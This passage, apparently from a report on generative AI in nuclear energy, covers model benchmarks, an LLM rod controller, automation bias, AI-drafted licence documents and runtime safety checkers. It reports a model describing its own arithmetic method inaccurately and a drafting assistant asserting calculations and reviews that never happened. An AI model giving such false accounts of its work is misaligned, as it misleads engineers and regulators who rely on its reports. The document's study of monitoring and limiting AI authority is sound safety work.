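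The worked explanations may also be unreliable. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given the correct answer to each question and told to explain why it was correct, so Gemma learned to imitate arguments written to fit a known conclusion. The examination gives full credit for a right choice even when the reasoning is bad, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether this did any harm.

Overlap between training and test questions appears to have had little effect on the best score. The NRC took 40 of the 50 questions in each exam directly from its question banks, so the researchers removed every training question whose text matched a test question. Some near-copies remained, but leaving out 93 test questions that resembled training questions changed the best score only from 79.77 to 79.80 per cent.

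Even a model with a perfect score would have been tested on only a small part of the job. The examination has no questions about plant-specific systems, technical specifications or emergency procedures. A human candidate must also pass a written examination on the plant and an operating test. Examiners know from long experience how people who pass the fundamentals examination go on to perform, but they have no such experience with language models. A leading commercial model of 2026 would probably do much better on these questions than Gemma did, though Hwang and colleagues did not test one.

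### A language model that moves control rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) went further and let a language model choose control-rod movements for a simulated pressurised water reactor. The model has 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It takes the starting and target power as text and outputs six numbers: a position, a start time and a speed for each of two groups of rods, called banks. The simulator carries out the command and returns the final power.

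The researchers trained three versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated manoeuvres, and ran each of them 2,000 times on new targets.

| Training manoeuvres | Within 1% of target power | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% of runs | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More data clearly helped. The largest version made no error above 10 per cent in 2,000 runs. For similar targets in this simulator, that implies, at 95 per cent confidence, that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 670 runs. Lee and colleagues' statement that its worst error was under 2 per cent cannot be right, because 53 runs missed the target by more than 5 per cent, and elsewhere they give the 99th percentile of the error as 7.22 per cent.

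All 53 of those failures came from power changes of less than 10 per cent, on which the model succeeded only 86 per cent of the time. A plant that made only small adjustments would therefore see about one manoeuvre in seven fail, compared with one in 38 overall. By the paper's counts, 52 of the 53 failures came from the 75 runs in which the model moved both banks at once.

The comparison with conventional control is also less impressive than it looks, because the simulator accepts only one command per run. The two conventional rules tested therefore couldn't measure the power along the way and correct it, as a real controller does. A simple proportional rule brought the power within 5 per cent of the target in 40.7 per cent of runs, and a version with six separate settings did so in 75.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim to beat modern controllers.

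The main model never receives the rods' positions, so it would issue the same command wherever they stood. Every run began with the banks in the same two places. The researchers trained another version that does read the positions and tested it from two starting arrangements. From the usual one, 99.6 per cent of runs came within 5 per cent of the target, and the worst error was 10.5 per cent. With the banks' positions swapped, those figures were 90.3 per cent and 21.2 per cent. This is partly because one bank has more rods in this simulated core and moves the power more with each step. Still, swapping the starting positions, a change any operator would understand, brought back the large errors that more training data had apparently removed.

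The experiment did not include faulty sensors, sticking rods, a sequence of manoeuvres or any kind of accident, and the model's output includes no measure of confidence. Lee and colleagues claim only that the model is reliable under the simulated conditions, which they distinguish from safety in a plant. Their results support this claim fairly well.

### Frontier models and the cost of higher reliability

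The models in these two experiments were much smaller than the best available. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried larger ones at a one-day workshop on 1 May 2025, which Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy*. Fourteen teams of specialists used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in fission and fusion research.

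The models were good at summarising literature, planning experiments and dividing a large problem into tasks. One team produced a concept paper in a few hours. Another used AI-written code to predict material degradation from sensor data, with a good statistical fit ($R^2$ of at least 0.90). But no team obtained production-ready code, and some received wrong parameter values or incorrect citations. The team that studied raising the power of a pressurised water reactor could not get working input files for its export-controlled simulation software.

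The workshop had no common scoring and no comparison with people working unaided, so an error rate can't be calculated from its results. The models it used are also well out of date. But even a more capable model would have difficulty without access to the restricted codes, unpublished data and paywalled articles that the teams lacked.

Progress since then has been fast. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. At a 50 per cent success rate, the horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above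 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

At 80 per cent success, the horizon for Mythos Preview falls to about three hours. Requiring a failure rate of one in five instead of one in two shortens the tasks it can complete by a factor of more than five. One failure in five is only slightly better than ONR's default of 3 failures in 10 demands, and the best claim ONR normally accepts is 2,000 times stricter than one in five.

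METR fits its results with a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success $P$ to the length of the task $t$:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the figures of 16 hours and three hours are exact, $\beta$ is about 0.83. If the curve held at higher reliability, the horizon would be about four minutes at 99 per cent, 14 seconds at 99.9 per cent, and under a second at 99.99 per cent. If the true 50 per cent horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and these times are shorter.

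These extrapolations go far beyond the data and describe an average over varied tasks, so they should not be treated as measurements. A model may be much more reliable than the curve implies on one narrow task that it repeats many times, but a licensee would need to measure that task directly. Still, the calculation shows that a model can double its horizon at 50 per cent and fail at short tasks far too often for a reactor, so reports of longer horizons are weak evidence that a model is suitable for safety functions.

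Few measurements exist of how generative models perform on nuclear work, partly because the industry has had no standard test. *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (Nuclear News, September 2025) reported that Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory planned to build one within six months. It would cover retrieval and question answering with public nuclear documents, and the company promised to release the data and software under open licences. An open test would let outsiders check vendors' claims, but it would need new questions regularly because developers can train on anything public. Atomic Canyon also sells retrieval software, so it should not be the only judge of good retrieval.

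### What interpretability can supply

If testing cannot demonstrate the required reliability, examining the model's internals might provide the missing evidence. Interpretability research tries to identify which parts of a network produce a given answer. The main example in the nuclear field is Lee's study of a small model adapted to boiling water reactors. Switching off six neurons slightly lowered the model's score for wording.

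Lee also assigned roles to individual neurons by reading the answers that changed. When he switched off one neuron, the model gave a nonsensical account of when operators should move from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidelines, so he describes it as a neuron for procedural logic. Switching off another raised the score slightly, from 0.150 to 0.152, and he suggests that this neuron had been making answers too simple. These guesses are reasonable to follow up, but a few altered answers cannot show that a neuron has only one role, or that it would matter for a differently worded question.

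The score may reflect style more than knowledge. The model's answers averaged 71 words before the adaptation and 23 afterwards, and a measure of overlap with reference answers can improve a good deal just because the answers become less conversational. The original model did make real errors, such as expanding BWR as "Bushel-Wall Reactor", but the study does not count such errors before and after the adaptation.

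Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model in more depth. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Tracing can therefore reveal that a model's explanation is wrong, which reading the explanation alone could not. However, the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

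A licensee can use methods like these to investigate failures and devise new tests. For example, tracing the mechanism behind a failure might show that a model confuses two pumps with similar names, and testers could then concentrate on such pairs. The methods do not yet provide a failure rate or a guarantee that the model will not use a different mechanism on the next prompt.

### What formal verification can supply

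Formal verification aims at a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. A common method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $h=\max(0,\,2x-1)$ and the input $x$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Then $h$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. If the output is $3h+0.5$, it must lie between 1.1 and 2.3, which proves that it stays below a limit of 2.5 for every input in the range.

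In larger networks these ranges become too wide. If the output is the difference between two neurons that both compute $h$, it is always zero, but a tool that treats the neurons separately can prove only that the output lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Better tools keep track of such connections or split the input range into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Tools have improved greatly since then, and teams in the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition worked on a wide variety of image classifiers and controllers. None of the competition's problems involved a general language model like those that write fault diagnoses.

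Generative models are hard to verify because of their inputs and tasks as well as their size. A sensor reading varies along a scale, so one proof can cover every reading between two values. Words have no such order, so a proof about one prompt may not extend to similar prompts, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of only ten tokens. A proof also requires an exact statement of what to prove, which an open-ended task such as fault diagnosis lacks.

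A language model can avoid most of these problems if its task is narrow enough. The rod controller of Lee and colleagues always starts from the same power and rod positions, so its only real input is the target. If engineers fixed its output by setting the temperature to zero and rounded the target to the nearest 0.1 per cent, there would be 1,001 possible targets between 50 per cent below the starting power and 50 per cent above it. They could run every one in the simulator and reject any command that missed its target. This would fully verify the controller for this task, as far as the simulator can be trusted. But they could then store the 1,001 checked commands in a table, and the plant would no longer need the language model.

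## Human review of AI output in control rooms and licence applications

Engineers could check all 1,001 commands of a narrow rod controller before using it, but nobody can list in advance everything an assistant might write about a pump fault or a licence condition. For such uses, suppliers and officials usually propose that a qualified person check each output before anyone acts on it. The Department of Energy (2026) states its principle for licensing documents as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Nicholas Buggs, chief enterprise architect in the NRC's information office, told a symposium in March that the agency's experts are "always validating" what AI tools produce, FedScoop reported. How much this review protects a plant depends on how many errors the experts catch.

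### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a maintenance planner gets a recommendation from an AI assistant to close valve 214 before technicians open a feedwater pump, but the right valve is 241. To catch the mistake, she has to know the system well enough to doubt the recommendation, or have time to find a drawing that did not come from the assistant and check it. She also has to be free to disagree, which is harder if rejecting a recommendation requires a written explanation and accepting one does not.

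Even then, she can catch only visible errors. She can find a wrong valve number by checking it against the drawing. But if the assistant leaves out a step, such as draining a pipe, no line of its answer is wrong, and she will probably notice the omission only if she has already thought the job through herself.

In a control room, time is likely to be the scarcest of these. ONR expects protection to start automatically against faults that develop within about 30 minutes, so an assistant would mostly advise on slower decisions. But the crew would still be reading alarms and following procedures while they judged its advice. If checking an answer takes as long as working it out, asking the assistant saves time only if they skip the check.

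*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* adds that operators need an accurate mental model of the AI, including its limitations, or their own performance may suffer under stress, and that they must keep this model up to date. That could be difficult with a tool that rarely fails, because operators see few of its failures, and the next version may fail differently.

### Experiments on automation bias

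Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on whether language models over-rely on software tools as people do. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how students in a simple flight simulation responded to errors by a computer aid that was usually right. The aid monitored the gauges and recommended actions, while a second group of students watched the gauges unaided. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the unaided group. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although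 accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

Professional experience helps reviewers reject wrong AI suggestions, but perhaps less than one would hope. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified about 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for the least experienced group were about 80 and 20 per cent.

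*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment with a generative model by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, involving 758 consultants. On work beyond the model's abilities, AI assistance lowered the consultants' performance by 19 percentage points. A newer model could probably do that work, but users would still have to recognise the tasks it could not do.

How much people say they trust a machine is weak evidence of how they will behave. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a ship-simulator study in which 82.5 per cent of cadets and 66.6 per cent of experienced navigators reported only slight trust. Many nevertheless kept trusting compromised automation, partly because trainees rarely questioned a set-up their instructors had prepared. A reactor crew might similarly assume that the plant would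 not have installed an assistant that gives bad advice.

None of these error rates carries over directly to reactor operators, who work in teams, follow written procedures and have separate instruments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable. No published experiment appears to have measured how often licensed operators catch a language model's mistakes. *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)* lists tools that have shown potential, including language models that explain faults and platforms meant to improve operators' awareness of the plant. Showing that such a tool can work does not establish how often operators would catch its mistakes, but simulator trials could measure this if they included deliberately wrong advice.

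### Twenty errors in a thousand outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. They find 16 and miss four, so one output in 250 is still wrong after review. At ten minutes per output, the review takes 167 hours, or about ten hours for each error found.

If a better model got only two outputs in 1,000 wrong and reviewers still caught 80 per cent of the errors, they would miss 0.4 on average. But they would work for about 100 hours between discoveries, and people who rarely find anything tend to search less well. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

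The table shows what a similar decline might do to document review. The catch rates in the second and third rows are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for nuclear documents.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share caught | Errors left after review | Improvement due to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4 | 5 times |
| 5 | 60% | 2 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 40% | 1.2 | 1.7 times |

The better model still leaves fewer errors after review, but the improvement is smaller than it was before review. A model that makes a tenth as many errors leaves almost a third as many after review. A licensee that measured an 80 per cent catch rate with the old model and applied it to the new one would claim 0.4 remaining errors when the true figure was 1.2.

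Adding a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers miss errors for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure like that of the four identical channels. If the second reviewer also caught 80 per cent of errors, independently of the first, an average of 0.8 of the four errors the first reviewer missed would remain. But suppose three of the four are plausible numbers that nobody can recognise as wrong without opening the source document, and neither reviewer opens it. The second reviewer can then catch only the fourth, and an average of 3.2 errors remain.

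A plant can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by inserting known errors into drafts, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers found 80 of 100 inserted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 71 and 87 per cent. The inserted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, and staff would have to remove them all before anyone used the documents. Inserting errors might also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find.

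### Letting people think first

Explanations can worsen automation bias, although they are a popular remedy for it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, research has found that they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A citation that opens the exact paragraph of a procedure probably makes checking that easy, but a page of fluent reasoning about a worn bearing may not, since the engineer would have to repeat the diagnosis to check it. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance.

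Siddique applies the same idea to hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong with a system. If they start from an AI draft, its categories influence which hazards they think of. Siddique estimates that they spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking what the draft contains, and less on looking for what it leaves out. They may doubt a hazard they found if the AI did not find it too. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. Siddique argues that these effects multiply.

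An example with invented numbers shows why the order of work could matter. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 80 per cent of the hazards, and an AI system finds 50 per cent, independently. If they work separately and pool their lists, together they find

$$1-(1-0.8)(1-0.5)=0.9$$

or 90 per cent. If the engineer reads the AI's list first, and each of the four effects leaves 90 per cent of the engineer's ability, the engineer's own share falls to $0.8\times0.9^4$, or about 52 per cent. Their combined total is then about 76 per cent, which is worse than the engineer alone. If each effect leaves 95 per cent, the total is 83 per cent, slightly better than the engineer alone.

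So the answer depends on the size of effects that nobody has measured in safety engineers, and Siddique's percentages are estimates. Assuming independence also favours the AI system, which may well find mainly the hazards that the engineer would have found anyway. Still, having the engineer work first and then ask the AI for gaps avoids most of the problem, and its main drawback is losing the time that management hoped to save.

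### The 208-page licensing demonstration

Officials' largest claims for AI drafting followed by human review concern licensing. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a joint project to generate engineering and safety analysis reports (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). In March 2026, the Energy Department reported a demonstration with Microsoft, the Idaho and Argonne laboratories, and Everstar. Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, turned a safety analysis written for the department's own approval process into 208 pages in the form of an NRC licence application. It took one day, and the department says a team would typically need four to six weeks.

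Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) states that the 208 pages were chapter 5 of an application. Gordian's main input was the preliminary safety analysis of a generic high-temperature gas reactor. It also received the safety analysis for the Idaho site and one for a microreactor test project, and could search NRC records and federal regulations. Specialists had written all three analyses, so people had already identified the hazards and decided how to control them. Gordian had to select, rearrange and restate their work.

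Specialists also wrote instructions, called "skill modules", for each step of Gordian's drafting, including a rule that Gordian state only what it could cite. The department has not said whether the one day includes writing those modules or reviewing the result.

One unnamed expert checked the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The Department of Energy says the document showed "quality, rigor, and depth", but a spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert had judged it more modestly, as "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The department published no count of errors and was still developing a scoring rubric when it announced the result. The demonstration therefore measured speed but not accuracy. First drafts written by people also contain errors, and the two can't be compared without error counts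 for both.

Using AI could save time even with careful review. If tracing each number to its source took half an hour per page, one person could review 208 pages in 104 hours, or about two and a half weeks, compared with about 600 hours for three people working for five weeks. But the review time is a guess, and a plant would also need time to correct any errors the reviewer found.

The spokesperson did disclose that Gordian had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. Suppose a coolant system normally runs at 60 to 65 bar and must never exceed 75. A draft that gives 65 as the safety limit would restrict the plant needlessly. A draft that gives 75 as the top of the normal range would remove the margin between normal operation and the safety limit. Both numbers are in the source document, so a reviewer who checks only that each number has a citation would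 accept either draft. The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the department's statement that Gordian's design ensures output that is "computed and verified, not inferred".

Gordian's ability to report missing or inconsistent information may prove more useful than its speed. The source analysis was preliminary, and the department says the tool identified the gaps in it "comprehensively". To support that claim, someone would have to list the gaps independently and count how many Gordian found. The department plans a pilot in a secure computer system, using approved safety analyses from willing participants. It also plans to have a second AI agent check drafts against NRC guidance, and the share of problems that agent catches would need to be measured too.

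### Idaho's tests on plant documents

Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory have published much more about errors. They studied power uprate applications, in which a plant asks the NRC for permission to run at a higher maximum power. Drafters of these applications rely heavily on the technical specifications, the part of a licence that sets operating limits and required tests.

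In the largest test, a model generated 450 questions from a real application for the Farley plant in Alabama, other models answered them, and a separate model graded each answer from 0 to 100. The laboratory's GPT-4o assistant had the best average, 58.7. Its average fell to 52.7 when it searched documents by simple word matching and to 46.3 when it searched them with Atomic Canyon's FERMI. FERMI also did worse than word matching with the other two models that Mapes and colleagues tested, although later versions of FERMI may have improved. The scores are rough because some questions did not name the plant and no person graded the answers.

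In a smaller test, the researchers asked five systems for the containment design pressure at six plants or units, covering 11 reactors. Three systems got two out of six right, one got four, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, in its "deep research" mode, got all six, taking about eight minutes per question. That system answered the question about Braidwood incorrectly when the researchers added the words "in psig" (a unit of pressure). Even six correct answers out of six are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate as high as 39 per cent.

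These systems date from February 2025, and current ones would very probably do better. One system, o1-pro, gave 50 psig for four of the six entries, and was right once. That is a plausible design pressure for a containment, so a reviewer would have no reason to doubt the number without opening the plant's safety report.

Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, report other errors, some much easier to spot than others. One model expanded MSLB (main steam line break) as "minor stationary leak", which any nuclear engineer would notice. A model also gave Farley's containment design pressure as 55 psig when it is 54. It had found 55 in square brackets in a generic document, where the brackets probably mark a value for each plant to replace with its own. A reviewer who followed the citation would find 55 there, and would have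 to know what the brackets meant.

The most serious errors occurred when models drafted text. The researchers asked the laboratory's assistant to write Farley's section on control rod drive mechanisms, the machinery that moves the rods, and gave it the same section from other plants' applications as examples. An expert found the wording mostly acceptable. But the draft stated that updated loads were within their limits, although nobody had calculated them. It also gave a maximum coolant temperature of 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F. With access to Farley's documents, the assistant still got the temperature wrong, again described reviews that had not taken place, and cited the wrong edition of an engineering code.

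The false claims about calculations probably came from the examples, where such statements were presumably true. This makes them hard to catch by reading, because a good application would contain the same statements. Only someone who knows which calculations the plant has performed can tell that they are false.

### Writing as a way of understanding

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that licensing exists to make licensees understand their risks. Unlike the earlier objections, this one would keep its force even if models made fewer mistakes. A licensee's engineers gain that understanding as they identify hazards, compare ways of controlling them, choose a design and explain why it is safe. The licensing document only records this reasoning, so if a model supplies the explanation, the licensee may have the document without having done the reasoning.

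Guerra and Khlaaf illustrate the point with a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks an OpenAI model to describe an image of an intake well from a plant's licence renewal application. They say that someone who needs help with such a picture would not be qualified to do licensing work. This is a fair criticism of the example, but a prompt chosen for an advertisement is weak evidence of how experienced engineers would use the tool.

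In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), safety-case specialist Robin Bloomfield distinguishes the struggle that leads people to produce good safety cases from the struggle that hinders them. Working out why a second pump would survive the fire that disables the first is the useful kind, while renumbering 300 cross-references almost certainly is not. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument is strong for the first kind of work but weak for the second.

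Some evidence suggests that AI assistance can give people a false sense of understanding. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people who had fluent AI help felt that they understood a lot but learned the least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot shifted their opinions towards the model's. Neither study involved safety engineers.

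Licensees already pay consultants and reactor vendors to write much of their safety analysis, and regulators accept this if the licensee keeps enough expertise to question the work. A language model's draft differs from this outside work because a consultant can explain why the analysis rejected an alternative, whereas a model asked the same question may generate a reason that played no part in the draft. A regulator could directly test how well the licensee's engineers understand an analysis by asking them to defend a safety limit without the document in front of them, and comparing those who wrote the analysis with those who reviewed an AI draft.

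No such comparison seems to exist, even outside the nuclear industry. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman reviewed the literature for NASA to find out whether research supported the enthusiasm for such uses. An American aviation roadmap had suggested that AI could generate certification documents automatically. According to Guerra and Khlaaf's summary, the review found no substantiated evidence that language models can appropriately generate safety arguments or parts of them. It also found no studies of what the different methods cost, or of how automation affects the people who supervise it.

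Graydon and Lehman also doubted that further training on safety arguments would be enough. A reviewer of a safety case looks for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. Some of the most important defeaters come from new knowledge, such as a recently discovered failure mechanism, and a model that imitates older arguments cannot be expected to supply them. It might still usefully remind people of known defeaters they had overlooked.

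Experiments on hazard analysis, a related task, suggest that models help unevenly. Siddique cites a study by Diemert and Weber in which 64 per cent of a model's responses contained useful information. In a study by Qi and colleagues, only 19 to 37 per cent of the accident scenarios that four leading models generated were valid. A model can make useful suggestions despite a high error rate, but errors matter much more in a licence application than in brainstorming. Graydon and Lehman concluded that automating safety cases "does not eliminate human involvement but rather changes the nature of that involvement", and might set people up to fail.

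Some of the numbers in Guerra and Khlaaf's report need updating. They cite a 2024 OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. The researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 models tended to get wrong, and the models answered from memory. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72 per cent on a revised version of the test. Neither result is much evidence of how well a tool that searches plant documents would perform.

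They also predict that careful review would take longer than writing without AI, and compare this with a finding that AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. That figure comes from METR's early 2025 trial of 16 programmers, who believed that AI had made them faster. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that AI made returning programmers about 18 per cent faster, but the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Programming is also a poor guide to licensing, since a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. The prediction about review time remains untested.

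Finally, they contrast the models' accuracy with the "95–99 percent" reliability that they say regulators expect of nuclear systems. Protection systems must be more reliable than that. One that worked 99 per cent of the time would fail once in 100 demands, ten times as often as the weakest claim in ONR's class 1 range allows. The figure may come from the confidence that ONR wants licensees to have in their claims. Correcting it widens the gap between language models and protection systems and does not affect the argument about understanding.

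### Tasks that do not need judgement

The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. The usual reply is that much of the work around a licence application involves little judgement, so a model can do it and engineers can do the rest. Parasoft, which has a commercial interest because it sells software-testing tools, responded to the NASA review by defending drafts that developers constrain to verifiable sources. Siddique, who has no product to defend in the paper, sets a stricter limit. In one arrangement Siddique describes, people do all the safety reasoning, and the AI is confined to formatting, filling in templates, documentation and cross-checking against standards.

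The case is strongest for consistency checks. Suppose a tool compares every mention of the containment's design pressure and flags that it is 54 psig in chapter 3 but 55 psig in chapter 6. If this is a false alarm, an engineer loses a few minutes. If the tool misses a discrepancy, the plant is no worse off, as long as people still make their own checks. Search has similar advantages when the user reads the original page. A ban on all generative AI would give up these benefits to prevent harm that comes mainly from using it to draft analysis.

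Siddique's arrangement works only with a clean boundary between auxiliary tasks and safety reasoning, though it allows for some errors there. That boundary is hard to maintain. Copying numbers from one document into another can require safety reasoning, even though it looks like formatting. If the new table has one column for safety limits and another for operating ranges, whoever fills it in has to know which number is which, and Gordian had trouble with this distinction.

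## Limiting the effect of errors and attacks through plant design

Reviewers will miss some errors, but engineers can design a plant so that a missed error does little harm. This is the strongest argument for using a generative model near equipment, because it does not depend on showing that the model is highly reliable. If a simple, verified mechanism limits what the model can do, the safety argument can rest mainly on that limit.

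Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or alter any item. A short verified routine then checks that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and it would still be correct if a person took the fast program's place.

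Other industries already accept this kind of argument. Sha's examples include a hospital pump that delivers morphine when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

The approach would also make updates easier. Testing has to start again when the supplier changes a model, but if safety depends on the limit, much of the demonstration remains valid. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating a model's capability from its authority. The model proposes actions, but it can carry them out only when other software confirms that certain conditions are met. They consider full verification of general-purpose models a long way off and argue that safe use should not have to wait for it.

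### Leaving the protection system alone

Every reactor already has a protection system that limits the effect of control errors. If a model took over part of normal control, and this conventional system kept its own sensors, electronics and trip settings, most bad commands would at worst cause a trip, which is an automatic shutdown. The number of bad commands the plant could tolerate would depend on how often they triggered the protection system.

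Take an invented example, in which the protection system has a pfd of 1 in 10,000. A controller that challenges it 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, produces

$$0.1\times10^{-4}=10^{-5}$$

unprotected events a year, meaning events in which the plant needed a trip and did not get one. A controller that challenges it 10 times a year produces $10^{-3}$. If all 94 US reactors used the first controller, they could expect one unprotected event in about 1,060 years. With the second, they could expect one in about 11 years. Operators and later layers of defence might still prevent an accident, but the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the controller.

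To make up that difference, the protection system would need a pfd of 1 in a million, which is a hundred times better than ONR normally accepts for one computer system. The licensee therefore still has to know how often the model challenges the protection system. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1 a year takes about 30 reactor-years without a challenge, such as three years at ten reactors. That is achievable, but the model would have to control those reactors before the evidence was complete.

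The multiplication is also valid only if the cause of the bad command doesn't impair the protection system. Suppose one bad command in 1,000 results from a blocked pressure line that feeds both systems, and the blockage also disables the trip. The pfd for the controller's errors then rises to about 1 in 900, eleven times the original figure. The protection system therefore needs separate sensors as well as separate software.

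### Checking commands before they reach the equipment

Trips are expensive, and each one depends on the protection system working, so designers can add a checker that stops bad commands earlier. The checker may have no way to tell whether a control command is the right one. Sha's solution checks only whether the plant would still be recoverable after the command is carried out.

In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the plant while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module switches to the verified controller whenever the unverified controller's next command might put the plant in a state from which the verified one could not recover. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller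 should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

In a simplified, invented example, a reactor trips when the water in a steam generator falls to 20 per cent, and a model sets the feedwater valve. A simple controller can take over, but needs eight seconds to restore the flow. If the model's command makes the level fall by 1 percentage point a second, the level drops another 8 points during the takeover. With 2 more points for sensor error and 1 for the one-second interval between checks, the checker must switch to the simple controller at 31 per cent. If the level is falling twice as fast, it must switch at 40 per cent. The checker therefore needs a physical calculation of where the level is heading, because a fixed limit on the water level would not be enough.

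*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which covers satellites, also describes filters that, instead of switching, change a bad command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Both kinds of filter work the same way whether the command comes from a person, a conventional controller or an AI system.

Each has a drawback, according to Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Filters that adjust commands can cause chattering (rapid back-and-forth corrections), which would wear out a valve. A Simplex design lets the unverified controller operate only within the region engineers have certified for the simple one. Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design for mobile robots and report that it maintained safety when they injected faults. For feedwater, though,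 a plant owner might reasonably ask what a language model would add in a region where a simple controller already works.

*GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating engineering and operations, uses the Simplex pattern at several levels. Learned agents do the high-performance work, validated solvers form the verified tier, and a rules engine switches between them. A similar arrangement would suit the rod controller that Lee and colleagues trained. If a checker had rejected every command that missed its target by more than 5 per cent in simulation, the fallback would have handled fewer than 3 per cent of the manoeuvres.

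With a checker, the licensee must still measure the model but can rely on a much weaker result. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 commands a year that would each cause a trip. A checker that misses one in 100 lets through ten a year, and one that misses one in 10,000 lets through 0.1. These are the two rates in the earlier example. But the second checker would have to meet ONR's most demanding software requirements. If the model proposed only ten such commands a year, a checker that missed one in 100 would be enough to achieve the lower rate. The licensee could therefore spend its effort on either the model or the checker.

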